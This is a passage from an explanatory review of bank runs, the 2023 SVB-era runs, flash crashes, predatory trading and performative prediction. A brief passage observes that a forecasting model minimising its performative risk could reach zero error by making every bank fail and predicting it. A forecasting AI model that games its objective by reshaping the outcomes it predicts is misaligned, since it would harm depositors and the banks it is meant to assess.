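More of these runs ended in survival than in failure, but the outcome depended heavily on the bank's condition. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of runs ended in failure, while the strongest tenth seldom failed. Strong banks also faced runs, though less often. According to *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the chance of a run in any one year was nearly 1% for the weakest tenth and about 0.25% for strong banks.

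Banks' financial statements alone predict runs less well than failures. The forecasts improve when Correia and colleagues add public news, such as a fall in the stock market, a rise in local business failures or a run on another bank in the same city. Runs that followed business failures were more likely to end in the bank's failure, presumably because the bank had lent to some of those businesses. Runs that followed a run on another bank were less likely to end in failure.

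They also looked for runs that newspapers blamed on false information or confusion, and found 53 on national banks. About 11% of these runs, or roughly six, ended in failure, and the banks that failed turned out to be weak or fraudulent. Six is a small sample, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

Strong banks survived runs by getting more money from their owners, borrowing from other banks, or making a show of bringing in truckloads of cash. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily suspended withdrawals, often while examiners checked that it was solvent.

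Who was withdrawing also mattered. The review describes the Emigrant Industrial Savings Bank in New York, which withstood a run by poorly informed customers in 1854 but had to suspend withdrawals in 1857, when better-informed customers started the run. In an Indian case, informed depositors left their money in the bank during a run based on a rumour, but led the withdrawals when the bank's solvency was in doubt. A run set off by a correct forecast would probably look more like the runs that informed depositors started.

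### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose from 2022. The FDIC, the federal insurer, covers deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. At SVB, 94% of deposits were uninsured, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026). SVB failed on 10 March 2023, Signature Bank of New York failed two days later, and First Republic failed that spring. Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank* quotes the FDIC's finding that SVB and Signature lost half their deposits in three business days. Fully insured customers mostly stayed, according to Reg Report's *Uninsured depositors* (2026).

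Other banks suffered runs that week without failing, and these runs are harder to identify because no queue forms outside. But departing depositors must send their money somewhere, and large transfers between American banks mostly go through Fedwire, a Federal Reserve payment system. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024, revised June 2026) uses confidential Fedwire records to find the runs.

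A large outflow may be normal for one bank and alarming for another, so they compared each bank with its own past. For each day they took the bank's net payments (money received minus money sent), subtracted its average over the year to February 2023, and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure usually varies:

z = (today's net payments − the bank's average) ÷ the bank's standard deviation.

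A bank whose payments normally balance and that loses $300 million in a day scores −6 if the standard deviation of its daily net payments is $50 million, and −1.5 if it is $200 million. Cipriani and colleagues counted a score below −5 as a run. Fewer than 0.2% of daily scores had been that low over the previous year, and they excluded any bank that had already scored that low.

They kept only the 663 banks that sent at least 30 payments a day, because the scores of banks with fewer payments are unreliable. They also left out payments to and from the Federal Home Loan Banks, because a bank facing a run often borrows from them and the incoming loan would hide the outflow.

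"Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time" identifies 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, though only SVB and Signature failed at the time. Almost all the runs happened on Friday 10 March, when five banks were affected, and Monday 13 March, when 19 were. Some banks had runs on both days. The worst-hit banks lost as much as 10% of their assets in a day.

A few large depositors withdrew most of the money. The value of payments sent by the banks that suffered runs roughly tripled, but the number of payments rose by only about 20%. Signature's customers made 1,600 withdrawals worth $18.6 billion, an average of $11.6 million each. Cipriani and colleagues found almost no sign of a run in the payment system that households mainly use.

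Public news affected the timing. Friday's outflows came mostly after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed. On Sunday the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, but large depositors at other banks kept withdrawing throughout Monday. Much of the money withdrawn on Friday went to the largest banks, which could see where it came from. On Monday the largest banks made about 30% less in payments of their own to the banks with runs, but did not cut their payments to other banks.

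Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits, especially deposits concentrated in a few accounts, were more likely to have a run. But many banks that were worse off on these measures did not. Share prices were a poor guide too, since only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% had a run. A stock market listing mattered more, as 18 of the 22 banks that had a run were listed, compared with 245 of the 663 in the sample. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that a share price acts as a public signal.

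The surviving banks borrowed rather than sell their bonds at a loss. At the median bank with a run, borrowing rose by 4.5% of assets while deposits fell by 4%. By the end of June, the average survivor had recovered its lost deposits but was paying significantly more interest on them.

### Did Twitter make it worse?

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compares regional banks that were discussed a lot on Twitter before the SVB run with banks that got less attention. Measuring attention beforehand matters because a bank in trouble attracts tweets. The much-discussed banks lost an estimated 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run (6.6 points in an earlier draft). They also lost more deposits in the first quarter of 2023 if they had other weaknesses that make runs likely.

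Negative sentiment in the tweets did not seem to add to the risk, but attention did, particularly when users shared the tweets widely. This fits the idea that depositors watch one another, since people who read a widely shared tweet also learn how many others have seen it.

However, the main estimate measures share prices, and the payment records show that share prices often fell sharply without a run. People also do not choose at random which banks to discuss. Cookson and colleagues find that other bank characteristics do not explain the effect, but they cannot rule out every difference between the two groups of banks.

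*Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in quieter years, using American banks from 2009 to 2022. Noncore deposits reacted 74% more strongly to poor results at the third of banks with the most tweets than at the third with the fewest. The number of tweets made no difference when profits were better than normal, or to core deposits, which are mostly insured or slow to move.

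### Insolvency or coordination failure?

Low recovery rates, examiners' reports and the accuracy of the forecasts all support the view that a run is usually how an insolvent bank fails. The March 2023 evidence better supports the view that runs are coordination failures among depositors at weak banks, some of which would have survived if depositors had stayed, because similar banks had different fates and the runs followed public news.

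The panic and bad-news explanations are compatible in a model with a run threshold, where weak but solvent banks can fail because depositors run. The historical evidence shows convincingly that runs rarely caused healthy banks to fail, but it is less clear for weak but solvent banks. The estimate of 8% to 22% depends on how much value a closure destroys, which nobody can observe directly.

Without loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks and the Federal Reserve, some of the banks that survived March 2023 might have had to sell bonds at a loss and become insolvent, so their survival does not settle whether the runs were panics. The review also cites a study of a large Greek bank during the debt crisis of 2014–2015, which attributed two thirds of withdrawals to worsening fundamentals and the rest to depositors' expectations about one another. The study covers only one bank in one crisis, but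 both forces were clearly at work there.

Forecasters can use banks' financial accounts to identify which banks are likely to fail over the next few years, but not to predict when a run will start.

### What if depositors were not slow?

The forecasts in *Failing Banks* work partly because depositors did not act on the same information, which was in the banks' public accounts. In the year before they failed, 48% of failing banks in the older data had a predicted chance above 20% of failing within three years. Depositors at failed banks lost 34% of their money on average. Correia and colleagues calculate that between a fifth and a half of these banks should have had to pay over five percentage points of extra interest to keep depositors who understood the risk, but in a sample from 1929, essentially no bank paid that much.

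Economists call such depositors sleepy, and the review uses a simple model to show how they keep a bank open. Suppose a bank has $100 in deposits, $20 in cash and $90 in loans. It is solvent if the loans bring in at least $80, or 89 cents for each dollar lent. If $80 of the deposits belong to people who never check, all the other depositors can withdraw their $20 at once and the bank can pay them in cash. Even if it is insolvent, it won't fail until its loans fall due.

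Now suppose that only $50 belongs to sleepy depositors, so depositors holding the other $50 can run on a bank with $20 in cash. If closing the bank destroys 20% of the value of its loans, a run can close it whenever the loans would have returned less than about $1.11 per dollar. Insolvent banks close sooner, but a run can now also close solvent banks whose loans would have returned between 89 cents and $1.11.

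Cheap AI models could make depositors more alert by reading every bank's accounts and reporting the findings to customers. Nobody has yet observed a banking system in which most depositors use AI this way, so the effects can only be inferred. Some would be good, since insolvent banks would have less time to run up losses, and banks that expected scrutiny might keep more capital.

The forecast above endangers weak but solvent banks. One in twenty of the banks it flags fails within the year. At the old loss rate of 34%, an uninsured depositor at a flagged bank expects to lose about 1.7% of her money if she stays, and moving it may take only a few minutes. She is right to leave, and so is every other uninsured depositor at these banks who reads the forecast. Yet 19 of the 20 banks would have lasted the year if their depositors had stayed. Historically, runs seldom killed solvent banks, but many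 depositors then were not paying attention, so that finding may not hold when they are.

There are reasons to expect a smaller change. These forecasts need only a few published figures and simple statistics, so depositors could have used them long before AI. Depositors may have lacked a reason to look, and AI would give them one only if it warned them without being asked. Fully insured depositors would still have little reason to move their money. But uninsured money remains a large part of the system. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics*, its share of deposits fell to 40.7% in mid-2024 and has risen gradually since. The large depositors who hold much of it needed only two days to run in March 2023. Researchers have also begun to test, with simulated depositors, whether AI systems would withdraw together.

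The modern model relies on net income, which leaves out losses on bonds that a bank has not sold, the kind that made SVB fail. Widespread use would also make the forecasts less accurate. If depositors left as soon as the published figures worsened, weak banks would close before years of bad accounts could build up, and more of the remaining failures would come from problems that do not show in the accounts, such as fraud.

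## What happens in a flash crash?

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices fell sharply at hundreds of American companies that had released no bad news, and most were back near their old levels within about half an hour. Most bank runs hit banks that were already weak, and a failed bank does not recover its deposits that quickly.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

In the United States, the CFTC regulates futures and the SEC regulates shares. Their staff spent almost five months reconstructing the day and published their findings in September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects those findings.

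The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Sellers of the contract gain when the index falls, so investors who own shares can sell it to protect themselves against losses. Each contract covered about $55,000 worth of shares and traded only electronically on the CME, a Chicago exchange.

Prices had already been falling that day, amid worries about Greece and an uncertain election in Britain. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. Buy orders in the E-mini's order book had also fallen to less than half their morning level.

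At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

Over the previous three days, about 5,900 contracts had traded in an average minute. At that rate the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed more than two hours. But trading sped up as the price fell, and so did the program's selling. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company, using people and programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

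At first, long-term investors, high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs bought what the program was selling. Arbitrageurs profit from price gaps between markets. When the E-mini became cheaper than SPY, a fund that holds the same 500 companies and trades like a share, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY or the companies' shares. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges.

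By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they began to sell. Over the next three minutes they cut their holdings by about 2,000 contracts while trading nearly 140,000. In much of this trading, one fast firm sold to another, which soon sold to a third. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato.

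Each of those trades added to the volume the selling program was following. Heavy trading is usually a sign that a large seller will find buyers, but here hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. By 2:45:28 the buy orders left in the book covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had dropped more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

The exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds, and the price steadied when trading resumed. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than half the total, and sold them over roughly the next six minutes while the price was rising. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the low point by itself, since the market absorbed most of it after buyers had returned.

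Individual shares reached their worst prices later than the E-mini. Many market makers in shares use systems that stop trading automatically when prices move too fast. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and how much more risk they could take. They also had to consider whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm that had bought one share and sold another with only one of the two trades. Some firms resumed trading with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, and others stayed out.

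Ordinary investors' orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. With few real offers left, some of these orders were matched with stub quotes, which are offers at absurd prices, such as one cent, that market makers posted only because they were required to quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares had almost returned to their levels before the drop.

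In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London, with spoofing, or placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders may have added to the pressure on the E-mini that day, but they are highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

### Did high-frequency traders behave differently?

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses the exchange's audit trail for 3 to 6 May 2010. The trail lists every E-mini trade, with the accounts on both sides, the time to the nearest second, and which side accepted the other's waiting order. It leaves out orders that never led to a trade, so it cannot show which firms cancelled their offers.

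More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. None carried an official label such as "market maker", so Kirilenko and colleagues sorted them by behaviour. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large position. On average over the three days before the crash, such an account had to end the day holding no more than 5% of what it had traded, and its holdings could vary only slightly during the day. They classed the 16 busiest of these accounts as "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 189 on an average day, as "Market Makers". Because they classified accounts using only the days before the crash, an account that behaved unusually during the crash stayed in its group.

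| | Share of trading, 3–5 May | Share of trading, 6 May | Largest net position, in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 34.2% | 28.6% | about 4,000 |
| Market Makers | 10.5% | 9.0% | about 1,500 |

The last column shows how little these firms were willing to hold. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The two groups in the table did nearly half of all trading on a normal day, but together they never held more than 6,000 contracts. A group that Kirilenko and colleagues call Opportunistic Traders bought most of the rest. This group probably included many arbitrageurs, who could hold more because they were selling shares at the same time.

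They then compared each group's buying and selling, second by second, with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. High Frequency Traders normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, then reversed after about ten seconds. This relationship hardly changed during the crash, and only one of the measured links between past prices and their trading differed by more than chance would explain. Market Makers normally did the opposite within each second, buying as the price fell, but during the crash they responded to price moves later than usual.

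The fastest firms did not panic, but their usual trading may have made the fall worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought minutes earlier, and the price fell further. On an ordinary day, other traders would probably have bought those contracts without much effect on the price, but that afternoon the order book was nearly empty.

On the days before the crash, High Frequency Traders placed 34% of the sell orders that used up waiting buy orders. Their share rose to 55% for the last 100 contracts sold this way before each step down in price, then fell to 15% just after the step. They were quick to take the last buy orders at the old price, then more willing to wait at the new one. Kirilenko and colleagues found a similar pattern on 6 May, the day of the crash.

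These results do not establish causes, because prices and traders' behaviour affect each other. They also cover only one contract in one week. But they suggest that a supervisor watching the fastest firms for unusual behaviour would have found little.

### When prices in different markets drift apart

The E-mini trades in one place, but American shares trade on a dozen exchanges and a number of private venues. Arbitrageurs connect these markets by buying a share where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive, so someone selling on one exchange can in effect reach buyers on all of them.

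Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that the connection between markets broke on 6 May 2010, leaving a large seller to depend on the buyers in one market. As evidence, Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the same share was trading at clearly different prices on different exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

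The E-mini's price diverged from SPY's. At the widest point, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Arbitrageurs normally close such a gap almost at once. The mutual fund company sold most of its contracts after the prices diverged, and Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2.4% to 5.6% of the sale's value.

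This and the regulators' account, in which arbitrageurs spread the selling from the E-mini to shares, can both be right if arbitrage worked for the first ten minutes or so and then failed. Arbitrage spreads a sale across many markets, so each falls a little, but when it stops, one market has to absorb the whole sale.

It is harder to say whether the break in arbitrage helped cause the crash or was a symptom of it, because a firm that no longer trusts the prices on its screens will stop arbitrage for the same reason it stops making markets. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive, and it comes from a single day.

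### Other flash episodes

Several later episodes had the same shape, though some went upwards, and they began in quite different ways.

| Date and market | Trigger | Size of the move | Duration | How much reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010, American shares | Large automated sale in a nervous market | Dow fell 5.5% in five minutes | About half an hour | Nearly all |
| 15 October 2014, American government bonds | No single trigger found | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points | 12 minutes | Nearly all |
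| 7 October 2016, sterling | No single trigger found | Fell about 9% against the dollar | Minutes | Most |
| 2 May 2022, European shares | Mistake in entering an order | Main Swedish index fell about 8% | Minutes | Most |
| 7 April 2025, American shares | False news report | S&P 500 went from 4.7% down on the day to 3.4% up | Under an hour | Most |
| 10 October 2025, cryptocurrencies | Tariff threat, then forced sales | Bitcoin fell more than 10% | Hours | Only part |

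On 15 October 2014, US Treasury bond prices jumped and fell back within 12 minutes, so yields, which move the opposite way, dropped and recovered. Weak US retail sales figures had moved the market an hour earlier, but no news came out during those 12 minutes. A joint investigation by the US authorities found that trading had reached record levels while the number of orders waiting in the book had shrunk, much as in the E-mini futures market in 2010.

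Sterling fell just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. The Bank for International Settlements investigated and blamed a combination of causes, including the hour, stop-loss orders, and sales by banks that had to hedge options, which are contracts whose value changes with the exchange rate.

The 2022 episode began when a Citigroup trader in London, meaning to sell $58 million of shares, typed a number into the wrong field and created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, and the trader cancelled the rest after about $1.4 billion of shares had been sold. It was a public holiday in Britain, so there were fewer traders than usual to buy them. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

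On 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of new American tariffs when a false report spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 jumped, then fell back when the White House denied the report. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index closed 9.5% higher. In the first minutes of each rise, traders watching only the price could not have told the flash episode of 7 April from the repricing of 9 April.

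The cryptocurrency crash that October began with real news, a threat by Trump to add 100% tariffs on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed to buy, and as prices fell, trading platforms automatically closed more than $19 billion of their positions in about a day. The news justified part of the fall, and that part did not reverse. The forced sales pushed prices down further.

### Investors who sell in case they have to

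Bernardo and Welch's model of a run on a market is the closest link between these episodes and bank runs. The 2002 version was introduced earlier, and the published version is *Liquidity and Financial Market Runs* (2004). With the earlier example's prices of £90 today and £60 in a forced sale tomorrow, an investor does better by selling today if her chance of having to sell tomorrow is above one quarter.

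Bernardo and Welch conclude that fear of a future need for cash, rather than the need itself, causes such a run. A market could therefore fall sharply on a day when hardly anyone needs cash.

The model assumes that market makers become reluctant to buy once they hold a lot. This fits the 2010 audit trail, in which the fastest firms refused to hold more than a few thousand contracts. The evidence that a crowd of frightened investors caused the crash is much weaker. The biggest seller was one company hedging its shares, and its program would have sold whatever the market conditions. If there was a run that afternoon, it was more likely among the firms that had been buying, which had good reason to leave before they were stuck with contracts they could not resell.

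### Traders who sell ahead of a forced seller

Some traders cannot choose when to sell. A fund that has borrowed money may have to sell when its lenders ask for more collateral, and an investor's rules may require a sale after prices fall. Long-term investors and other large traders might be expected to profit by buying from them.

According to *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005), traders who know that someone else has to sell often sell first, let the forced sale push the price down, and then buy back more cheaply. The paper calls this predatory trading.

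In their model, the price of an asset depends on how much of it large traders hold between them:

p = μ − λ(S − X).

Here μ is the asset's fundamental value, S is the total supply, X is the amount that large traders hold, and λ measures how illiquid the market is. Long-term investors hold the rest and will buy more only at a lower price.

Suppose a share's fundamental value is £100, the supply is 50,000 shares, and the price is £1 below that value for every 1,000 shares long-term investors hold. A distressed fund owns 20,000 shares and a rival owns 10,000, so long-term investors hold the other 20,000 and the price is £80. The fund must sell all its shares, and the rival can take on at most 10,000 more.

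If the rival helps, it buys the fund's first 10,000 shares at £80. The fund sells the other 10,000 to long-term investors as the price falls to £70. The fund raises £1.55 million in total.

If the rival preys on the fund, both sell 10,000 shares at once and the price drops to £60. The rival then buys the fund's remaining 10,000 shares at £60. Finally it buys 10,000 more from long-term investors, which brings the price back up to £70.

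| | Rival helps | Rival preys |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | £70 | £60 |
| Final price | £70 | £70 |
| Cash the fund raises | £1.55 million | £1.30 million |
| What the rival pays, after its own sales, to end with 20,000 shares | £0.80 million | £0.55 million |

By preying on the fund, the rival gains £250,000 at the fund's expense. The price also falls £10 too far and then recovers, making the V shape of a flash crash, although the share's fundamental value never changed. A fund that plans for an emergency using what a sale costs in normal times will underestimate its loss, because the market becomes less liquid just when the fund has to sell.

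Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that predatory trading is profitable when the market is illiquid and the distressed position is large compared with what other traders could buy. It is most intense when there are few predators, because a larger number would compete with one another to buy. Predators can also push an otherwise safe trader into distress, and the lower price may then put other traders at risk.

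The evidence cited for predatory trading, in which traders exploit sales they expect others to make, is mostly anecdotal. Traders allegedly sold ahead of Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, when it got into trouble in 1998. An official inquiry into the 1987 stock market crash described some institutions following computer rules that sold shares as prices fell, and other firms selling because they expected those sales. The selling program of 2010 was predictable in much the same way, but nobody has shown that other traders exploited it. The E-mini's order book does not show who is trading, and the fastest firms were trading as usual.

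A trader in trouble therefore has a reason to keep quiet, and even asking for a loan may reveal the trouble. Silicon Valley Bank faced a similar problem on 8 March 2023, when it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and wanted to raise new capital, and the run came the next day.

A predatory trader only needs to know that someone else will soon have to sell an asset, not the asset's fundamental value. Trading on an accurate forecast of other people's selling is enough to make the price overshoot.

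### Where the likeness to a bank run ends

In a bank run, the bank pays each depositor a fixed sum until its money runs out, but shareholders are not promised a fixed price. Each sale lowers the price for the next seller, so late sellers get less than the first but seldom nothing, and selling becomes less attractive as the price falls.

If a share worth £100 has already dropped to £70, an owner who can wait gives up £30 by selling, so she has no reason to join the rush unless she thinks the share is really worth less. The people under pressure to sell are those who might have to sell before the price recovers, especially if they have borrowed. At a failing bank, by contrast, every uninsured depositor is under pressure to withdraw, whether or not she needs cash.

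Markets can also recover because low prices attract buyers, who can end the run. That is why the E-mini could rise in 2010 while the program that had pushed it down was still selling. Nobody can rescue Anna and Ben's bank by offering to buy its deposits at a discount while the queue is moving, because each depositor in the queue still hopes for the full £100.

A price recovers from a flash crash only if buyers are present, have money to spend and believe that the price is too low. Few people were trading sterling when it crashed around midnight in 2016. In 2010 many trading firms stayed out of the share market because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They came back once it was clear that nothing had happened to the companies whose shares had fallen.

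A bank run destroys some of the value of the bank's loans, whereas a share price that drops and recovers mostly moves money between traders. In 2010, the people who bought from the mutual fund company gained what it lost by selling too cheaply.

The difference is smaller for investment funds that let customers cash out daily. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that when customers leave such a fund, predatory traders may sell before the fund does, and the extra losses may drive out more customers.

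## How can a correct forecast cause a crash?

The predatory traders in the last section profit from knowing that a fund will have to sell, and depositors leave a weak bank because they know its loans are bad. Both groups act on something true and can bring down a price or a bank without an outside shock. The aftermath differs because the fund eventually finishes selling, but the bank's loans are still bad.

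### Three triggers

A forecast of value is about what an asset or bank is worth, like the prediction that Anna and Ben's builder will repay only £190. It causes a repricing, and only the part of the fall that takes the price below that worth should reverse.

A forecast of trades predicts what other people will have to sell. Suppose a fund that owns many of a company's shares must sell them by Friday. Predatory traders sell before it does, and the price drops. After the fund finishes selling, most of the drop should reverse, though the new owners may want a slightly lower price for holding more shares than they planned.

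A sound bank brought down by a self-fulfilling forecast does not recover, because it has already sold its loans at low prices. In a share market, recovery depends on whether the low price harms the company. A firm that must issue new shares next week to repay a loan may fail if a forecast of its failure halves the share price first. If the firm doesn't need to raise money, its business carries on as before, and the share price recovers when buyers eventually notice this.

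| Trigger | Example | What should reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of value | The builder will repay £190, not £240 | Only the part of the fall that overshoots |
| Forecast of trades | A fund must sell 20,000 shares by Friday | Most of the fall, once the sale ends |
| Self-fulfilling forecast | A bank with good loans will fail this week | Nothing, once the bank has sold its loans |

Real crashes combine falling asset values, forced selling and runs. Someone who learns that a bank's property loans have lost value can also work out that indebted shareholders will have to sell and that other depositors may withdraw their money.

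### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A self-defeating forecast fails because people act on it. For example, a supervisor learns that a bank will probably fail and makes it raise capital, so the bank survives. The warning has served its purpose, but it looks wrong.

In the historical data on American banks, about one flagged bank in twenty failed within a year. Suppose a supervisor has a list of 100 such banks, five of which will fail if nobody does anything. If the supervisor steps in and saves four of them, only one fails, and the list seems one-fifth as accurate. If a newspaper instead publishes the same list, and depositors run until 40 of the banks have failed, the list seems eight times as accurate.

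Retraining makes this worse. A model trained on the supervisor's record will stop flagging banks of this kind, because they rarely fail in that record. The supervisor then stops stepping in, and the banks start failing again.

One remedy is to hold back a random share of the warnings and see what happens to those banks, but some banks fail that a warning would have saved. Another is to compare banks just above the cutoff for a warning with banks just below it. This doesn't require holding back warnings, but it measures the warning's effect only on borderline banks. If supervisors act on every warning, they can't observe what would have happened to the warned banks without one.

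### Can a published forecast of behaviour be right?

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of that title. His main example was an imaginary bank in 1932 that was sound until a rumour of insolvency caused a run. In his definition, the belief has to be false at the start. He also described a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that makes itself false. A correct forecast of value is neither, since it was true before anyone heard it.

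In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (*Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*) asked whether a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for that reaction. If publishing the forecast p leads to the outcome F(p), the forecast is right only if F(p) = p.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if there were no forecasts, and that for every point above 50% in a published forecast, 0.5% of voters switch to the underdog. A forecast of 60% is then wrong because it produces a vote of 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% produces a vote of 56.7% and is correct.

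Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that such a number exists whenever F is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph, a continuous line from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal.

Rules with cutoffs can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose a bank will certainly fail without help, and a supervisor rescues any bank with a published risk above 50%. The bank survives if its published risk is 80% and fails if it is 20%, and no other number is accurate either. If the supervisor instead rescued banks at random, with a chance equal to the published risk, a forecast of 50% would be right on average.

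The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast. There may be several, and they need not be equally good for the people concerned.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists now study the same problem in models that learn from data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary learning methods assume that the data stay the same whichever model people use. The paper replaces this assumption with a feedback map, D(m), which gives the data that result when people use model m.

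The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that it brings about itself. Two kinds of model then stand out:

- A model m is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data D(m). Its owner could retrain it on the results of its own use and get the same model back.
- A model m is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest of all, counting how each alternative model would have changed the data.

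*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that an optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's, and is often lower.

Most firms deal with changing data by retraining their models repeatedly. Whether the model converges depends on three quantities. ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β, and that without such conditions it may never converge. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

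When the model is a single number and its loss is half the squared prediction error, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Suppose 4% of a group of banks would fail in a year if no forecast were published. A model's predicted failure rate is published, people react to it, and the next year's model predicts the rate that resulted.

| Effect of each extra point in the forecast | Successive forecasts | Result |
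|---|---|---|
| Half a point fewer failures | 4%, 2%, 3%, 2.5% | Settles at about 2.7% |
| Half a point more failures | 4%, 6%, 7%, 7.5% | Settles at 8% |
| One and a half points more failures | 4%, 10%, 19%, 32.5% | Rises until every bank fails |

In the middle row, the final forecast of 8% is exactly right, and it has caused half of the failures.

A stable point can even be the worst possible setting. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which this happens whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and a model with a single setting m has an error of m²/2 − mz on a data point z. The best setting for given data is the average of z. If people's reactions make that average 0.8m, each round of retraining shrinks m by a fifth, so m converges to zero. But the performative risk is m²/2 − 0.8m², or −0.3m², which is highest at zero.

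Aiming for the lowest performative risk can also be dangerous, because a model can lower its error by making the world easier to predict. If 8% of banks fail and the forecast for each is 8%, the average squared error is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.07. A forecaster who made every bank fail and forecast a 100% chance of failure for each would have an error of zero.

In these formulas the feedback depends on the model's internal settings, which depositors never see. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes it depend on the model's predictions instead, which suits a bank better. Much of the later work is about faster or steadier ways to reach a stable point. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one method that combines results from several earlier rounds of training, and others meant to protect groups that the data underrepresent. A bank supervisor can't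 use these methods to judge whether the stable point is a good outcome.

### A bank with two correct forecasts

Diamond's bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and plans to pay $1.81 to those who wait. Its investment is certain to double, and a quarter of its depositors need their money early. Suppose a widely trusted forecaster publishes a probability that the bank will fail. Each depositor who can wait withdraws early if the published probability is above a personal cutoff. The cutoffs are spread evenly from 10% to 90%.

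If the published probability is p, between 10% and 90%, the total share withdrawing is

n = 0.25 + 0.75 × (p − 0.10) ÷ 0.80.

The bank runs out of money when n reaches 78.1%. Solving for p gives 66.7%.

| Published chance of failure | Share withdrawing | Paid to those who wait | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 25% | $1.81 | Bank survives |
| 30% | 43.8% | $1.56 | Bank survives |
| 50% | 62.5% | $1.07 | Bank survives |
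| 60% | 71.9% | $0.57 | Bank survives |
| 70% | 81.3% | nothing | Bank fails |
| 90% or more | 100% | nobody waits | Bank fails |

Every forecast above about 67% causes the bank to fail, and every lower one lets it survive, so only forecasts of 0% and 100% are exactly right. If the forecaster published 60% for a hundred banks like this one, all hundred would survive, and the next forecast would be lower. If it published 70%, all hundred would fail, and the next forecast would be 100%. Retraining settles in both cases, but the final forecast depends on the starting one. Both final forecasts would be perfectly accurate, but in the second case a hundred sound banks would have failed because of the forecast.

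Lower forecasts also do harm if they are above about 43%. The bank then survives but pays less to those who wait than to those who withdraw, so the depositors who waited regret it.

This can happen even when the loans are risky. Suppose the investment has a 40% chance of failing. A 40% forecast of bank failure is then correct, since the bank gets through the early withdrawals and fails later only if the investment does. A forecast of 100% is also correct, because it starts a run. But if the investment has a 70% chance of failing, publishing an honest forecast of 70% starts a run that makes the bank certain to fail, so the forecast is no longer correct.

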